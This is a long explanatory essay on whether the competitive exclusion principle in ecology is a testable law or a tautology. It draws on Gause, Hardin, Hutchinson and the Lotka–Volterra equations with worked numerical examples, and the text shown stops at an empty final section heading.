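# Is the competitive exclusion principle a testable law or a tautology?

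## The principle, and why its status is disputed

The competitive exclusion principle is the ecological proposition that two species competing completely for the same resources in the same place cannot live together indefinitely; one eventually displaces the other. Its best-known wording, "Complete competitors cannot coexist", comes from the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1960 paper, *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*. Older books call the principle Gause's principle or the Lotka–Volterra principle, after people who worked on it in the 1920s and 1930s.

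Ecologists have used the idea to explain why similar animals eat different food, and why a newcomer sometimes drives out a native species. They have never agreed on what kind of statement it is. Some consider it a law of nature, which observation could in principle refute. Others suspect it is a tautology, a statement true by logic or definition alone, in which case it would hold whatever animals and plants did.

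### Competition, niches and coexistence

A limiting factor is a resource or other condition whose level determines how fast a population grows, and which the population itself changes. Food is one example, since animals eat it, and light is another, since tall plants shade the ground below them. Temperature also affects growth, but a population of fish does not use up the warmth of a lake, so temperature is not normally a limiting factor in this sense. Two species that depend on the same limiting factor compete even if they never meet, because each leaves less of it for the other.

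The English ecologist Charles Elton used the word "niche" in 1927 for a species' role in its community. The Russian biologist G. F. Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), explained Elton's term as a species' "habits, food and mode of life". He illustrated it with four species of tern that his colleague A. N. Formosov had watched in 1923 on Jorilgatch, an island in the Black Sea. The birds nested side by side in one colony of many hundreds and chased off predators together, but they were not close rivals because they fed apart. The sandwich tern caught fish in the open sea, and the blackbeak tern hunted locusts and lizards on the steppe. The other two both fished near the shore, the little tern in swampy shallows and the common tern somewhat further out.

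Complete competitors are populations in the same place that depend in the same way on the same limiting factors. Exclusion means that one of them dies out while the other persists. Two species coexist when both persist indefinitely and each can recover after becoming rare. Finding both in a survey is not enough to show coexistence, since a species in slow decline can share a wood for decades with the species replacing it.

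### The Lotka–Volterra equations

The mathematics starts from a single species. Gause put five *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, into a tube with half a cubic centimetre of food medium and counted them daily. The population grew quickly, then slowly, and levelled off at about 375. The standard description of such growth is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN (1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of individuals, and dN/dt is the rate at which that number changes. The growth rate r is the rate per head when nothing limits the population, which Gause estimated at 2.309 a day for his *Paramecium*. K is the carrying capacity, the number at which growth stops, which was 375 in his tubes. The bracket is the share of places still vacant. It fell from 94.5 percent on the first day of the *Paramecium* culture to 1.6 percent on the fourth, so by then the population was achieving hardly any of its potential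 growth.

A second species takes up some of those places. The Lotka–Volterra competition equations add it to the bracket:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ [1 − (N₁ + αN₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ [1 − (N₂ + βN₁)/K₂]

The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the species. N, r and K mean what they did before, with each K measured when that species lives alone. The new symbols, α and β, are competition coefficients. One individual of species 2 takes up as much of species 1's room as α individuals of species 1 would, and β is the corresponding number for the effect of species 1 on species 2. If the species have entirely separate niches, both coefficients are zero.

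Whether the two species coexist stably depends on whether each can increase when it is rare and the other is at its carrying capacity. With species 2 at its carrying capacity K₂ and species 1 very rare, the first bracket becomes 1 − αK₂/K₁. Species 1 can increase only if this is positive, which requires α < K₁/K₂. The same reasoning for species 2 gives β < K₂/K₁. Both inequalities hold when each species limits its own growth more than the other's.

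Karev and Berezovskaya (2018) list the other outcomes in *Struggle for Existence*. If only one inequality holds, the species that can increase when rare wins. If neither holds, the winner depends on the starting numbers. (Their verbal explanation of coexistence reverses the condition by making competition within a species weaker than competition between species.) The growth rates r₁ and r₂ affect how quickly the populations reach an outcome, but not whether the species can coexist.

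Suppose the carrying capacity is 1000 for species 1 and 900 for species 2, and both competition coefficients are 1, so an individual of either species takes up as much room as an individual of the other. When a few individuals of species 1 join 900 of species 2, the bracket in species 1's growth equation is 1 − 900/1000 = 0.1, and the newcomers increase. When a few individuals of species 2 join 1000 of species 1, the bracket in species 2's equation is 1 − 1000/900, or about −0.11, and the newcomers die out. Species 1 ends at 1000 and species 2 at zero.

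Now set both coefficients at 0.5. Each species can increase when rare, because 0.5 is less than both 1000/900 and 900/1000. The numbers settle where both brackets equal zero:

N₁ = (K₁ − αK₂)/(1 − αβ) = (1000 − 450)/0.75 ≈ 733

N₂ = (K₂ − βK₁)/(1 − αβ) = (900 − 500)/0.75 ≈ 533

Together that makes about 1267 individuals, more than either species could reach alone, since the two now draw partly on different things.

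Competition can be complete even when the coefficients are not both 1. Macmillan's textbook page *The theory of competition is an extension of logistic growth models* describes rabbits and squirrels that share one food, with one squirrel equivalent to half a rabbit. With rabbits as species 1, α is 0.5 and β is 2. Coexistence would then require the rabbits' carrying capacity to be both more than half the squirrels' (from the first inequality) and less than half (from the second), which is impossible. The same contradiction arises whenever the species differ only in how much of one common food each individual takes, because α and β are then reciprocals. One species is therefore excluded unless the two are exactly tied.

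The equations alone do not imply that competitors exclude each other. Karev and Berezovskaya stress that the equations allow coexistence over a large range of values. Exclusion follows once the coefficients describe complete competitors, so it matters a great deal how researchers determine that two real species are complete competitors. The coefficients also depend on the conditions. Gause cites a report that the flatworm *Planaria montenegrina* did better than *Planaria gonocephala* below 13 or 14 °C and worse above it.

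### How the idea took shape

Charles Darwin had already written that the struggle is generally more severe between species of the same genus, since they tend to have similar habits and constitutions. Joseph Grinnell, an American naturalist with field experience but no equations, came much closer to the principle in 1904. In a passage that Hardin reprints, Grinnell wrote that two species with about the same food habits were unlikely to stay evenly balanced in one region for long: "One will crowd out the other." He added that several species could share a locality only by adapting to different foods or ways of getting food.

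The equations came from mathematicians who did not always know of one another's work. The Italian Vito Volterra (1926) announced results on species that live in association in *Fluctuations in the Abundance of a Species considered Mathematically*, and in the same year he worked out the case of two species competing for the same food. He assumed that every individual of either species reduces the food by a fixed amount, and that each species' growth rate falls in proportion to the total reduction. In an English account, Volterra (1928) presented this competition as part of the "struggle for life", which could be studied through changes in numbers.

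In *The growth of mixed populations* (1932, reprinted as Lotka 1978), Alfred Lotka showed that his more general theory covered Volterra's case. He set aside one special solution because it required an exact relation between two coefficients, which he called "infinitely improbable" in practice. He also noted that J. B. S. Haldane had reached a similar conclusion in 1924 about two inherited forms competing within a species.

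Gause tested the theory in the laboratory, with yeasts and single-celled animals in test tubes. He also stated the principle, writing that his equations allowed no equilibrium between competitors in the same niche and that "One of the species must eventually disappear". He attached the condition that the coefficients have their "usual" values, without specifying them. Hardin thought it odd to name the idea after Gause, and quoted three British biologists, Gilbert, Reynoldson and Hobart, who had wrongly written in 1952 that nothing in Gause resembled it. Karev and Berezovskaya quote Gause's passage against Hardin. Gause himself gave priority for the idea to Volterra, Lotka and Haldane.

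Gause's name became attached to the principle largely through English ecologists, above all David Lack, who studied the finches of the Galápagos Islands. Lack at first thought that the differences between the finches' beaks had no adaptive significance for feeding, but he changed his mind after reading Gause. He reasoned that two species that ate the same food and had the same other needs in one habitat were most unlikely to be equally well adapted, so one should eliminate the other. Yet three species of ground finch lived together on the same islands, so Lack concluded in 1947 that "there must be some factor which prevents these species from effectively competing".

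By then the idea had already divided his colleagues. On 21 March 1944 about sixty people met at Burlington House in London for a British Ecological Society symposium, recorded in a *Journal of Ecology* notice as *Symposium on 'The Ecology of Closely Allied Species'* (1945). The discussion centred on what the participants called Gause's contention, that two species with similar ecology cannot live together in the same place. Lack, Elton and George Varley supported it. Captain Cyril Diver attacked it, arguing that the mathematical and experimental work had dangerously oversimplified matters. He pointed out that "similar ecology" was hard to define, and he listed many closely matching species of plants and animals that apparently lived and fed together.

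Diver's examples look like straightforward counterevidence, but a supporter could answer each one as Lack did with the finches, by supposing that some difference between the species had gone unnoticed.

### The case that divides critics and defenders

Suppose an ecologist puts two species together in one place, and they seem alike in food, habits and every other respect that might matter. If one dies out, she reports that the principle has passed a test. If both persist, she concludes that they must differ in some way she missed, and looks for the difference. Gilbert and his colleagues saw "a danger of a circular process" in this. Hardin, who described the procedure in order to defend it, held that facts could neither prove nor disprove the principle.

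The procedure is empty if persistence is the only evidence for the difference. "Complete competitors" would then mean only "species of which one dies out", and nobody could ever observe an exception. The equations can be used in the same circular way. If two species with carrying capacities of 1000 and 900 settle at 700 and 400, solving for the coefficients gives α = (1000 − 700)/400 = 0.75 and β = (900 − 400)/700, about 0.71. Both values meet the condition for coexistence, so the theory appears to explain the outcome, though it has predicted nothing. The same calculation gives suitable coefficients for every steady pair of numbers in which the two species' shares of their own carrying capacities (here 0.70 and 0.44) add up to more than one. An ecologist who had measured α and β beforehand and found both to be 1 would have predicted the loss of species 2, and would now have to admit that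 something was wrong.

Extinction can also be poor evidence for the principle, and counting every disappearance as support is as careless as explaining away every survival. In the 1920s the American grey squirrel was replacing the native red squirrel in parts of England, and Elton, whom Gause quotes, wrote that nobody knew why. The grey squirrel might have driven out the red by competition, or changed conditions might have removed the red squirrel first and left an empty niche. Even where competition is the cause, the two species need not have been complete competitors. With α at 0.5, β at 1 and the same carrying capacities as before, species 2 still dies out, although the two species use their surroundings differently.

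The procedure becomes legitimate if the ecologist can establish the difference from evidence other than the survival of both species. Formosov did this with the terns by watching where they hunted and what they caught. But any two species differ in something, so the difference must affect what limits the populations and be large enough to bring both coefficients below their thresholds. It should also lead to a further prediction that could fail. For example, if the sandwich terns lost their fishing grounds at sea and had to feed in the shallows exactly as the little terns do, and fish were the only thing limiting both species, one of them should disappear from the island.

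The ecologist may still look for a difference and find none. She can reasonably search for longer, since a few seasons of fieldwork can easily miss a food eaten only in winter or a disease that strikes one species harder. But she has to be able to say what result would end the search. Suppose she measures the limiting factors and how each species depends on them, finds no difference, and sees each species recover when rare. Observation can count against the principle if she would then accept that two complete competitors were living together, but not if she would go on assuming a hidden difference whatever she measured.

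## Hardin's 1960 statement and his claim that facts cannot test it

Hardin, a biologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, lectured on the principle in Los Angeles on 24 November 1959 to mark the centenary of Darwin's *Origin of Species*. The lecture became his 1960 paper. British ecologists had by then been arguing about the principle for fifteen years, and Hardin thought many ecologists had misunderstood what kind of claim it was.

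### Four ambiguous words

Hardin pointed out that all four words in "Complete competitors cannot coexist" are ambiguous. He did not list the ambiguities, but they are easy to find. "Complete" might mean that two species eat all the same foods, or only that they share whichever food runs short. "Competitors" might mean species that fight over nesting holes, or species that merely use up the same supply. "Cannot" might express a logical impossibility, a law of nature or a very low probability. "Coexist" does not specify a length of time, so a fisherman would say that two fish species coexist if they share a lake for a thousand years, but a geologist might not.

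Hardin chose the wording deliberately, because he thought nobody yet understood the exact limits of the principle and a precise-looking formula would hide that. He called this danger the "threat of clarity". He also liked that the sentence "seems brutal and dogmatic", because he believed people found the principle painful and preferred not to think about it.

This is a reasonable way to choose a slogan for unfinished research, but it is hard to reconcile with the same paper's claim that theory alone establishes that the principle is true. A mathematical proof needs terms with fixed meanings, so whatever Lotka and Volterra proved was narrower than the maxim. Anyone who quotes the maxim as proven has to explain which meaning of each word the proof used.

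### The conditions and the axiom of inequality

Hardin spelled the maxim out as a conditional statement about two populations that do not interbreed. Population A will eventually displace population B completely, and B will become extinct, if:

- A and B "do the same thing", which he explained as occupying precisely the same niche in Elton's sense;
- they live in the same geographic territory; and
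- A multiplies "even the least bit faster" than B.

He called this the weak form. It leaves open what happens to two populations that multiply at exactly the same rate.

In practice, he wrote, ecologists always use a stronger form, which no longer has an "if" in front of the difference in multiplication. To get it he added the axiom of inequality, the premise that no two things or processes in the real world are precisely equal. He granted that the axiom is often trivial when applied to objects, since one postage stamp is as good as another. For competing rates of multiplication he thought it was never trivial, because even a tiny difference compounds. One of the two populations must therefore be multiplying faster, and exclusion follows whenever they share a niche and a territory. (The same axiom would seem to rule out two populations with precisely the same niche, as Real, Báez and colleagues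 (2022) object in *Making the competitive exclusion principle operational at the biogeographical scale*.)

None of these conditions requires a shortage of anything. Two snail species can play the same role on the same rocks, and so share a niche in Elton's sense, without harming each other if the algae grow faster than both can graze. Ecologists were already raising this objection. Hutchinson (1957), in *Concluding Remarks*, reported H. G. Andrewartha's view that animals normally have more than enough food, and added that unpublished data on cone snails showed this strikingly. The conclusion that one species will die out requires a limiting factor as well as a shared role. Hardin left this factor out of his conditions but included it in the example he used to persuade readers who disliked mathematics.

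### The savings bank

Hardin imagined a bank with two depositors, one earning 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined balance reaches two million dollars, the bank seizes one million, taking from each in proportion to his holdings. The interest rates stand for how efficiently two competing species produce offspring, and the ceiling on the combined balance stands for the finite food and shelter of any real environment. Hardin concluded that the depositor with the higher rate will eventually have all the money, however small the difference in rates.

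He gave no figures for how long this takes, but they are easy to work out. Suppose the two accounts start equal. Each year the ratio of the better-paid account to the other grows by a factor of

1.0201 / 1.02 ≈ 1.000098

The seizures do not affect the ratio, because they halve both accounts. The time the ratio takes to double is therefore

ln 2 / ln(1.0201/1.02) ≈ 7,070 years

By then the bank has made about 200 seizures, one every 35 years, and the worse-paid depositor still holds a third of the money. For him to be down to a penny against his rival's million dollars, the ratio has to reach 100 million, which takes

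ln 100,000,000 / ln(1.0201/1.02) ≈ 188,000 years

If the bank's two rates were 3 percent and 2 percent, the same fall would take about 1,900 years. The waiting time is roughly inversely proportional to the difference between the rates, and the axiom of inequality guarantees only that the difference is not zero, so there is no upper limit on how long "ultimately" can be. Finding both populations still present after ten thousand years does not refute the strong form, because the advantage may be smaller than the observer supposed. The finding would count against it only if someone had first measured the advantage and calculated from it when exclusion should have happened.

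Hardin wrote that in geological time even a small competitive difference brings rapid extermination, and 188,000 years is short by the standards of the fossil record. But it is long enough for the climate to change drastically, whereas the bank's interest rates stay fixed. Hutchinson argued that if conditions keep reversing which species has the advantage before either is eliminated, both may survive. If competition is much slower than changes in the weather, good and bad years average out, and one species should eventually eliminate the other unless something exceptional interrupts competition. He thought it just conceivable that such an interruption had happened to the giant tortoises of Rodrigues and Mauritius. If several species really did live together there, their populations may have grown so slowly that people killed them all before competition had finished.

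The result depends on both the ceiling and the unequal interest rates. Without the ceiling, the worse-paid depositor's share would still dwindle towards nothing, but he would get richer every year. With it, his balance eventually shrinks too, and it reaches zero only because, as Hardin noted in passing, a penny cannot be subdivided.

### What "multiplies faster" can mean

Real populations grow quickly when there is room and slowly when they are crowded, so one species can multiply faster at low numbers and the other at high numbers. The Lotka–Volterra equations show how much this matters. With complete overlap both competition coefficients are 1, and the growth rates per head are:

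species 1: r₁(1 − N/K₁)

species 2: r₂(1 − N/K₂)

where N is now the total number of both species together. Take carrying capacities of 1000 and 900, as before, and let r₁ be 0.5 a day and r₂ be 2 a day. In separate, uncrowded cultures species 2 multiplies four times as fast. If a few of each go into one container, species 2 races ahead at first. But when the total reaches about 871 the two rates per head are equal, and beyond that point species 1 is the faster. At 900 species 2 stops growing altogether, while species 1 still increases by 0.05 a day per head. It pushes the total past 900, species 2 starts to shrink, and the container ends up with 1000 of species 1 and none of species 2.

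So if "multiplies faster" refers to each species' growth rate when alone and uncrowded, the weak form predicts the wrong winner here. The phrase could instead mean that A gains on B whenever the two are together, by a margin that never shrinks to zero. The weak form is then true, but only because its condition already implies that B's share must fall towards zero, which anyone can work out without knowing any biology.

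Carrying capacity is a better candidate, since an ecologist can measure it for each species alone and then predict the winner. But the species with the larger carrying capacity can still lose. *Competition*, a chapter from a theoretical-ecology course, gives the example of a closed container with 100 units of nutrient, each either free or locked up in living organisms. Species A can keep its numbers steady on 10 free units, and each individual locks up 0.3 units, so alone it reaches (100 − 10)/0.3 = 300 individuals. Species B needs 20 free units, but each individual locks up only 0.1, so alone it reaches 800. B still loses, because A reduces the free nutrient to 10 units, which is too little for B to survive. Comparing the number of individuals is misleading here because an individual of A holds more nutrient than an individual of B. Measured by the nutrient it holds, A's population is the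 larger, with 90 units against 80.

The evolutionary biologist James Mallet (2012), in *The struggle for existence*, uses an older form of the logistic equation that shows why the growth rate alone decides the outcome in the bank. Growth per head is r − cN, where c (α in Mallet's paper) measures how much each extra individual slows growth. The population levels off at r/c, so carrying capacity is a result of r and c. If every individual slows both species equally, c is the same for both, and the species with the higher r also has the higher carrying capacity and wins. This happens in the bank because each seizure takes the same proportion of both accounts. In the container with 1000 and 900 places, c is 0.0005 for species 1 and about 0.0022 for species 2, so crowding slows the fast breeder's growth more than four times as much.

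A small change to the bank has the same effect. Suppose each seizure took 51 percent of the higher-interest account and 49 percent of the other. The depositor with the higher rate would lose about 4 percent relative to his rival each time and regain only a third of 1 percent from 35 years of extra interest, so he would end up with nothing.

Mallet became interested in the problem because of two *Heliconius* butterflies in Ecuador. They are nearly identical in size and ecology, yet they replace each other within a zone about 5 kilometres wide, where wet forest gives way to dry. He had assumed that each had the higher growth rate in its own kind of forest, and was puzzled that growth rates do not affect the outcome in the usual form of the equations. He also cites an analysis of 128 studies in which toxic chemicals lowered growth rates and population levels almost in proportion. This is good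 evidence that growth rate (r) and carrying capacity (K) are linked within a species, but the studies compared poisoned and unpoisoned populations of the same species, so they cannot establish that the faster breeder of two species will have the larger carrying capacity.

### Why Hardin thought facts could not decide

Hardin based his claim that facts cannot test the principle on the mixing experiment described earlier. In it, a believer takes the extinction of one species as proof, but if both survive, looks for a hidden difference between them. Hardin quoted Gilbert and his colleagues on the danger of a circular process and added, "Indeed there is," but he still thought the procedure was justified.

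Hardin defended the principle empirically by arguing from ignorance: ecologists rarely know enough about two species to predict which will exclude the other, so when both persist it is sensible to suspect that something has escaped notice. His main evidence was the work of Thomas Park, who had spent more than a decade keeping two species of flour beetle, *Tribolium confusum* and *Tribolium castaneum*, together in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but under some fixed conditions the winner varied between trials.

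If ecologists know too little to be sure that two surviving species are alike, they also know too little to be sure that two species were alike when one died out, so this ignorance weakens apparent confirmations of the principle as much as apparent exceptions. Park's beetles are also awkward for Hardin's own conditions. When the winner varies under the same experimental conditions, an ecologist cannot say beforehand which population "multiplies faster" and is tempted to choose whichever one survived. Hardin wrote that the principle "is obeyed" in every one of Park's experiments, but by his own account a container in which both beetles persisted would not have counted as a violation. Real and colleagues mention that such containers appeared later, in work by Leslie and others published in 1968, and that researchers found them difficult to interpret.

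The one prediction Hardin made has the same problem. He wrote that when two formerly separate species, A and B, come together, either A will extinguish B, or B will extinguish A, or the two "are (or must become) ecologically different". This rules out only the case in which both species persist together and never differ ecologically. To recognize that case, an ecologist would need a way to establish that two species do not differ, and Hardin offered none.

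### Testing a whole model

Hardin's theoretical defence was that scientists never test laws one at a time. He compared the principle with Newton's first law of motion, which nobody can test in isolation either. He argued that researchers test a whole conceptual model by deriving predictions from it. When a prediction fails, they change the model, but no rule of procedure determines which part they change, and aesthetic judgement plays some role in the choice. Philosophers call a similar argument the Duhem–Quine thesis, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine.

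The general point is sound, but it helps Hardin only if somebody has stated the rest of the model. Suppose an ecologist writes down that a single food limits both species, that the sealed container stays at a constant temperature, that individuals of both species use the same amount of food, and that the carrying capacities are 1000 for the first species and 900 for the second. She predicts that the second species will disappear. If both species settle at steady numbers instead, at least one of her assumptions is wrong or her reasoning from them is faulty, and she can check each assumption separately. She might find that the second species also eats a film of bacteria on the glass. She would then revise her assumptions and predict that the species will die out if she keeps the glass clean. If every assumption passes its check and both species still persist, she can no longer blame the failure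 on an assumption rather than on the principle.

Without such a list, a believer can always blame some factor that nobody has thought of yet. Hardin admitted that ecologists had no such list in 1960, so his defence rested on a model that did not yet exist. "What the whole ecological system is, we do not yet know," he wrote, and he called making it explicit an immediate task.

Hardin's argument also fails to support the loyalty he wanted. He described it as a defence of adhering to the principle "come-hell-or-high-water". But if no rule determines which part of a failed model has to go, ecologists may drop the principle if models that include it keep failing. Hardin claimed that theory proves the principle, in which case observations have no bearing on it, but he defended this claim by arguing that the principle is part of a model that observations do test, in which case they bear on it indirectly.

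Hardin cited Hutchinson's 1957 paper, among other works, as a set-theory proof that the principle is formally true. Hutchinson had represented a species' niche as a region in an abstract space, with one axis for each environmental variable that affects the species. He wrote that this approach did not show whether the principle was valid, "but merely where we should look for its verification or falsification". His version of the principle is an empirical generalization that two species do not both persist under the same conditions in the region where their niches overlap. He added that if this proved false everywhere, the likely explanation would be that resources never limit populations in nature. He dismissed the case of two species with identical niches, which is the case Hardin's maxim describes, as "quasi-tautological" and too improbable to be of empirical interest.

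Hutchinson also saw how a believer could protect even the empirical version from contrary evidence. In the coastal mountains of Oregon, the salamander *Plethodon dunni* can keep its relative *Plethodon vehiculum* out of the best sites. But in ordinary years many sites that look entirely suitable are empty, so competition for sites can hardly limit the animals except in unusually dry years. Hutchinson wrote that an extreme supporter of the principle could answer that an investigator with a salamander's senses would know the empty sites were unsuitable. He called this "pure supposition", and complained that one could endlessly invent hypotheses to explain a particular case by ever subtler forms of competition.

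### Beyond ecology

Hardin thought that the principle applied well outside ecology. He extended it to alternative versions of a gene, which compete within a population much as species compete within a habitat. In economics, he claimed that every competitor knows that unrestrained competition leaves a single victor, and he saw cartels, fair-trade laws and slightly different products as ways to avoid that outcome. Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley (2022), in *Moving beyond the "Diversity Paradox"*, read the economics as part of his justification for the principle, but he presented it mainly as an application. The economic version has the same weakness as the ecological one, because if two shops on one street both stay open, a believer can always find some difference between their goods or customers.

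The ecologist Lamont Cole replied in *Science* that August with *Competitive Exclusion* (1960). He saw little justification for believing the principle as usually formulated, and warned that such a "trite maxim" might lead people to neglect important evidence. Hardin, by contrast, wanted ecologists to account for "every instance of apparent coexistence" and expected them to learn a great deal by doing so. His demand requires ecologists to explain coexistence but not exclusion, and many still accept it. Simha and colleagues surveyed the 100 most highly cited recent articles on species diversity and coexistence and found that 30 opened by presenting diversity as an unsolved puzzle.

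## What it would mean to call the principle a tautology

Hardin accepted that facts could not test the principle, and many critics thought this made it a tautology. The philosopher Brady, in *Natural Selection and the Criteria by Which a Theory Is Judged*, quotes a German saying that is plainly a tautology: "If the cock crows from the manure pile it will rain — or it won't." No weather could contradict the saying, so nobody learns anything about the weather from it.

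The competitive exclusion principle does not look like that, and people who call it a tautology may have any of five complaints in mind:

- It is true by definition. "Complete competitors" simply means species that cannot coexist, as "husbands" means married men.
- It is a theorem. Mathematicians deduced it from a model, and no observation can upset a valid deduction.
- Ecologists use it circularly. They find out whether two species are complete competitors by waiting to see whether one dies out.
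- It is empty. No two species ever meet its condition, so it is true only in the way that it is true that all unicorns are vegetarians.
- Its supporters can always rescue it. Whatever happens, they can add an assumption that reconciles the outcome with the principle.

Answering one of these objections may not answer the others. For example, someone who objects to circular use of the principle may still accept the mathematics.

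A pond in Connecticut shows how the complaints differ. Diatoms are single-celled algae whose glassy shells last for thousands of years in mud. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) cited Ruth Patrick's study of the shells at the bottom of Linsley Pond, where *Stephanodiscus astrea* and *Melosira ambigua* must have lived together for long periods. The pond was one of his examples of lakes where the same diatoms stayed common for centuries or millennia under fairly uniform conditions. Planktonic algae all need much the same things, and lake water in summer is so short of nutrients that he expected competition to be extremely severe, yet neither diatom eliminated the other.

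### Definition or theorem

If the principle is true by definition, the coexistence of the two diatoms in the pond is not a puzzle. They coexisted, so they were not complete competitors, and nobody needs to examine the water to conclude this. We can avoid the tautology by defining complete competitors by their limiting factors, without mentioning the outcome. A person can understand that phosphate alone limits both diatoms without knowing that one of them should disappear.

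The principle can also become a tautology through the definition of "niche". The philosopher Eliot (2011), in *Competition Theory and Channeling Explanation*, points out that if a niche is defined as something a species must occupy exclusively in order to last, then a large enough overlap between niches entails exclusion, leaving nothing to discover.

At least some versions of the principle are theorems, as the complaint says, but this is a weaker objection than it seems. A valid proof shows that if certain assumptions about growth and resources hold, one species will disappear. That conditional cannot be false, but whether the assumptions hold in Linsley Pond is a question of fact, and so is whether one of the diatoms disappeared. Since both persisted, at least one of the assumptions must have been wrong there.

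Hutchinson wrote that the principle follows from a fairly simple set of postulates, so if an objection to it is valid in some case, one or more of the biological postulates must be wrong in that case. He called the theory "analytically true and in a certain sense tautological", and thought this was why an investigator could trust it even when its conclusion turned out to be false. If a valid deduction leads to a false conclusion, at least one premise is false and the investigator can check each one, whereas a rough rule of thumb that fails in a lake may simply be unreliable.

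Hutchinson examined whether the principle's premises hold for plankton. One premise is that the water is uniform. Light fades with depth, but turbulence keeps most algae from staying at any one depth, so he doubted that differences in light did much to help species coexist. Another premise is that the species only harm each other. But some algae need vitamins that others release, and an efficient species that needs vitamins can form a stable mixture with a less efficient one that produces more than it uses. Hutchinson was reasonably certain that this happens in nature. He and Robert MacArthur had also worked out that two competitors can sometimes both survive if a predator limits only one of them.

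Hutchinson doubted that vitamins and predators could account for dozens of species living together, and for the open ocean he saw no alternative to the idea that conditions change before competition can finish. That idea was hard to reconcile with Linsley Pond, where diatoms kept turning up in the mud, because some species should die out by chance if a variable environment controls the competition. He therefore questioned whether the plankton in lakes is a self-contained community. J. W. G. Lund had found that *Melosira* sinks to the bottom when the water is too calm, and other plankton may come from the plants and mud near the shore and stay only temporarily.

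This is a good defence of using a theorem in research, but it depends on a complete list of premises. If one is missing, the investigator may check all the others and still not find the false one. Armstrong and McGehee (1980) describe proofs, including their own, that two species can coexist on one resource even in an environment that is constant in time and uniform in space, so a list containing only the shared resource, constancy and uniformity is incomplete.

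Hutchinson's reference to the theory's "empirical falsification" can also mislead, because observations of a lake cannot falsify an analytic truth. The plankton falsified the expectation that lakes satisfy the postulates. Observations of lakes could, however, help to falsify the empirical generalization about overlapping niches that Hutchinson put forward under the principle's name in 1957.

The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen considered the principle analytic and thought the interesting question was how widely its assumptions hold in nature. He thought that people who called the principle false, such as Cole, had missed this question. It concerns the principle's domain, a term he defined in *Domains, Deduction, the Predictive Method, and Darwin* as the set of circumstances to which a proposition would apply if it were true. He also disliked calling deductions "tautological", except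 in a strictly formal sense, because a deduction can have results that nobody saw in the premises. He argued that a biologist who justifies a claim by deduction has to test the assumptions, just as other biologists have to test predictions.

Van Valen found it strange that people dissatisfied with deductions in biology had no such trouble with mathematics. Brady gives a reason for their dissatisfaction in discussing a similar remark by J. B. S. Haldane. Biologists want to know why something happened, but mathematicians do not offer their theorems as causes of anything. The theorem alone cannot explain the diatoms' survival, because someone still has to find out which of its assumptions failed in Linsley Pond.

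### Circular use

An ecologist would be using the circular reasoning that worried Gilbert and his colleagues if her only evidence that the two diatoms had different niches were that both were in the mud. The fault would lie in her inference, and she could make the same mistake with a sound theorem.

To avoid it, she could grow each species alone, before looking at the mud, and measure how much phosphate and silica it needs to maintain its population. If phosphate runs short first for both species, she should predict that the one able to survive on less of it displaced the other. If *Stephanodiscus* runs out of phosphate first and *Melosira* runs out of silica first, coexistence is possible, and she can calculate whether it should have happened at the concentrations in the pond. Either way, the shells could show that her prediction is wrong.

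Eliot quotes a textbook by Michael Begon and colleagues, who wrote that ecologists often struggle to establish that two competitors' niches differ and that "it is impossible to prove the absence" of a difference. He replies, correctly, that practical difficulties and vague concepts do not make a statement a tautology. For example, the claim that the Atlantic contained an even number of herring at noon yesterday is untestable in practice, but it is not true by definition. Hardin's claim was about testing, however, and Eliot's reply does not help an ecologist find out whether the principle is true of her two diatoms.

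### Conditions that no species meets

*Stephanodiscus* and *Melosira* belong to different genera and have shells of different shapes, so they are very unlikely to need exactly the same amount of everything. If the principle applies only to species with identical needs, it does not apply to these two, or perhaps to any two species. If it applies to none, it is what logicians call vacuously true, because nothing satisfies its "if" clause.

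The answer is to show that exclusion also follows when competition is less than complete. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, take carrying capacities of 1000 and 900 again, and let both competition coefficients have the same value, a. Species 2 can increase when rare only if

a < 900/1000 = 0.9

At a = 0.95 the two species do not compete completely, but species 2 still dies out. If the carrying capacities were 1000 and 990, the threshold would be 0.99, so more evenly matched species can coexist with a smaller difference in their needs. This also makes Begon's problem easier, because an ecologist can predict exclusion without proving that the niches are identical. If she has measured the carrying capacities as 1000 and 900, and both coefficients as 0.95 with an error of 0.02 either way, she has shown that any difference is too small to save species 2, provided that the equations fit the two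 species.

The principle might also be empty because conditions never stay constant long enough for competition to finish. Hutchinson granted that if populations rarely approach equilibrium, an analytically true principle is "at first sight of little empirical interest". He argued that whether changing conditions interrupt competition depends partly on how fast the organisms breed. Laboratory animals in controlled conditions can finish competing before anything changes. Plankton and many insects, with generations of days or weeks, do not normally reach equilibrium, but birds and mammals compete through many changes of season and can approach it.

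Hutchinson thought this might explain who believed in the principle. Its leading proponents were laboratory workers or zoologists who studied wild vertebrates, while leading critics such as Andrewartha and Birch had mostly studied insects in the field. Both groups may have been right about the animals they studied.

### Saving assumptions

Suppose the ecologist has measured the competitors independently, so she is no longer reasoning in a circle. She predicts that *Stephanodiscus* would eliminate *Melosira*, and then finds both in every layer of mud. A supporter of the principle can still propose that *Melosira* lived on a vitamin she did not test for, that something ate *Stephanodiscus*, or that *Melosira* kept dying out and returning from a nearby lake.

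Hutchinson considered the last of these. It was "always possible to suppose", he wrote, but he did not think it a reasonable explanation of such a regular presence. The ecologist could look for layers without any *Melosira* shells, which repeated extinctions ought to have left behind if the layers are thin enough. Even a gap would need careful handling, as a calculation that Hutchinson made for a different purpose shows. If each individual is equally likely to divide or die, the probability that a population of N individuals has died out by chance after t generations is

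p = [t/(1 + t)]ᴺ

One alga per litre in the top metre of a lake of one square kilometre makes a billion individuals, though an ecologist using ordinary methods would hardly detect them. For the chance of extinction to reach 1 percent takes about

t ≈ −N/ln p = 1,000,000,000/4.6 ≈ 220 million generations

which for most such algae is more than a million years. So a species could be missing from the samples for centuries without being extinct.

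Adding an assumption after a failed prediction can be legitimate. Brady gives the example of a feather that falls more slowly than a stone. A physicist who blames air resistance does not abandon the law of gravity, since the law describes only what gravity contributes to the fall. She can test her explanation by pumping out the air and dropping both again. The supporter who suggests a vitamin can likewise test his by growing *Melosira* with and without it. The complaint is justified only if he replaces each explanation that fails with a new one.

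### Peters and his critics

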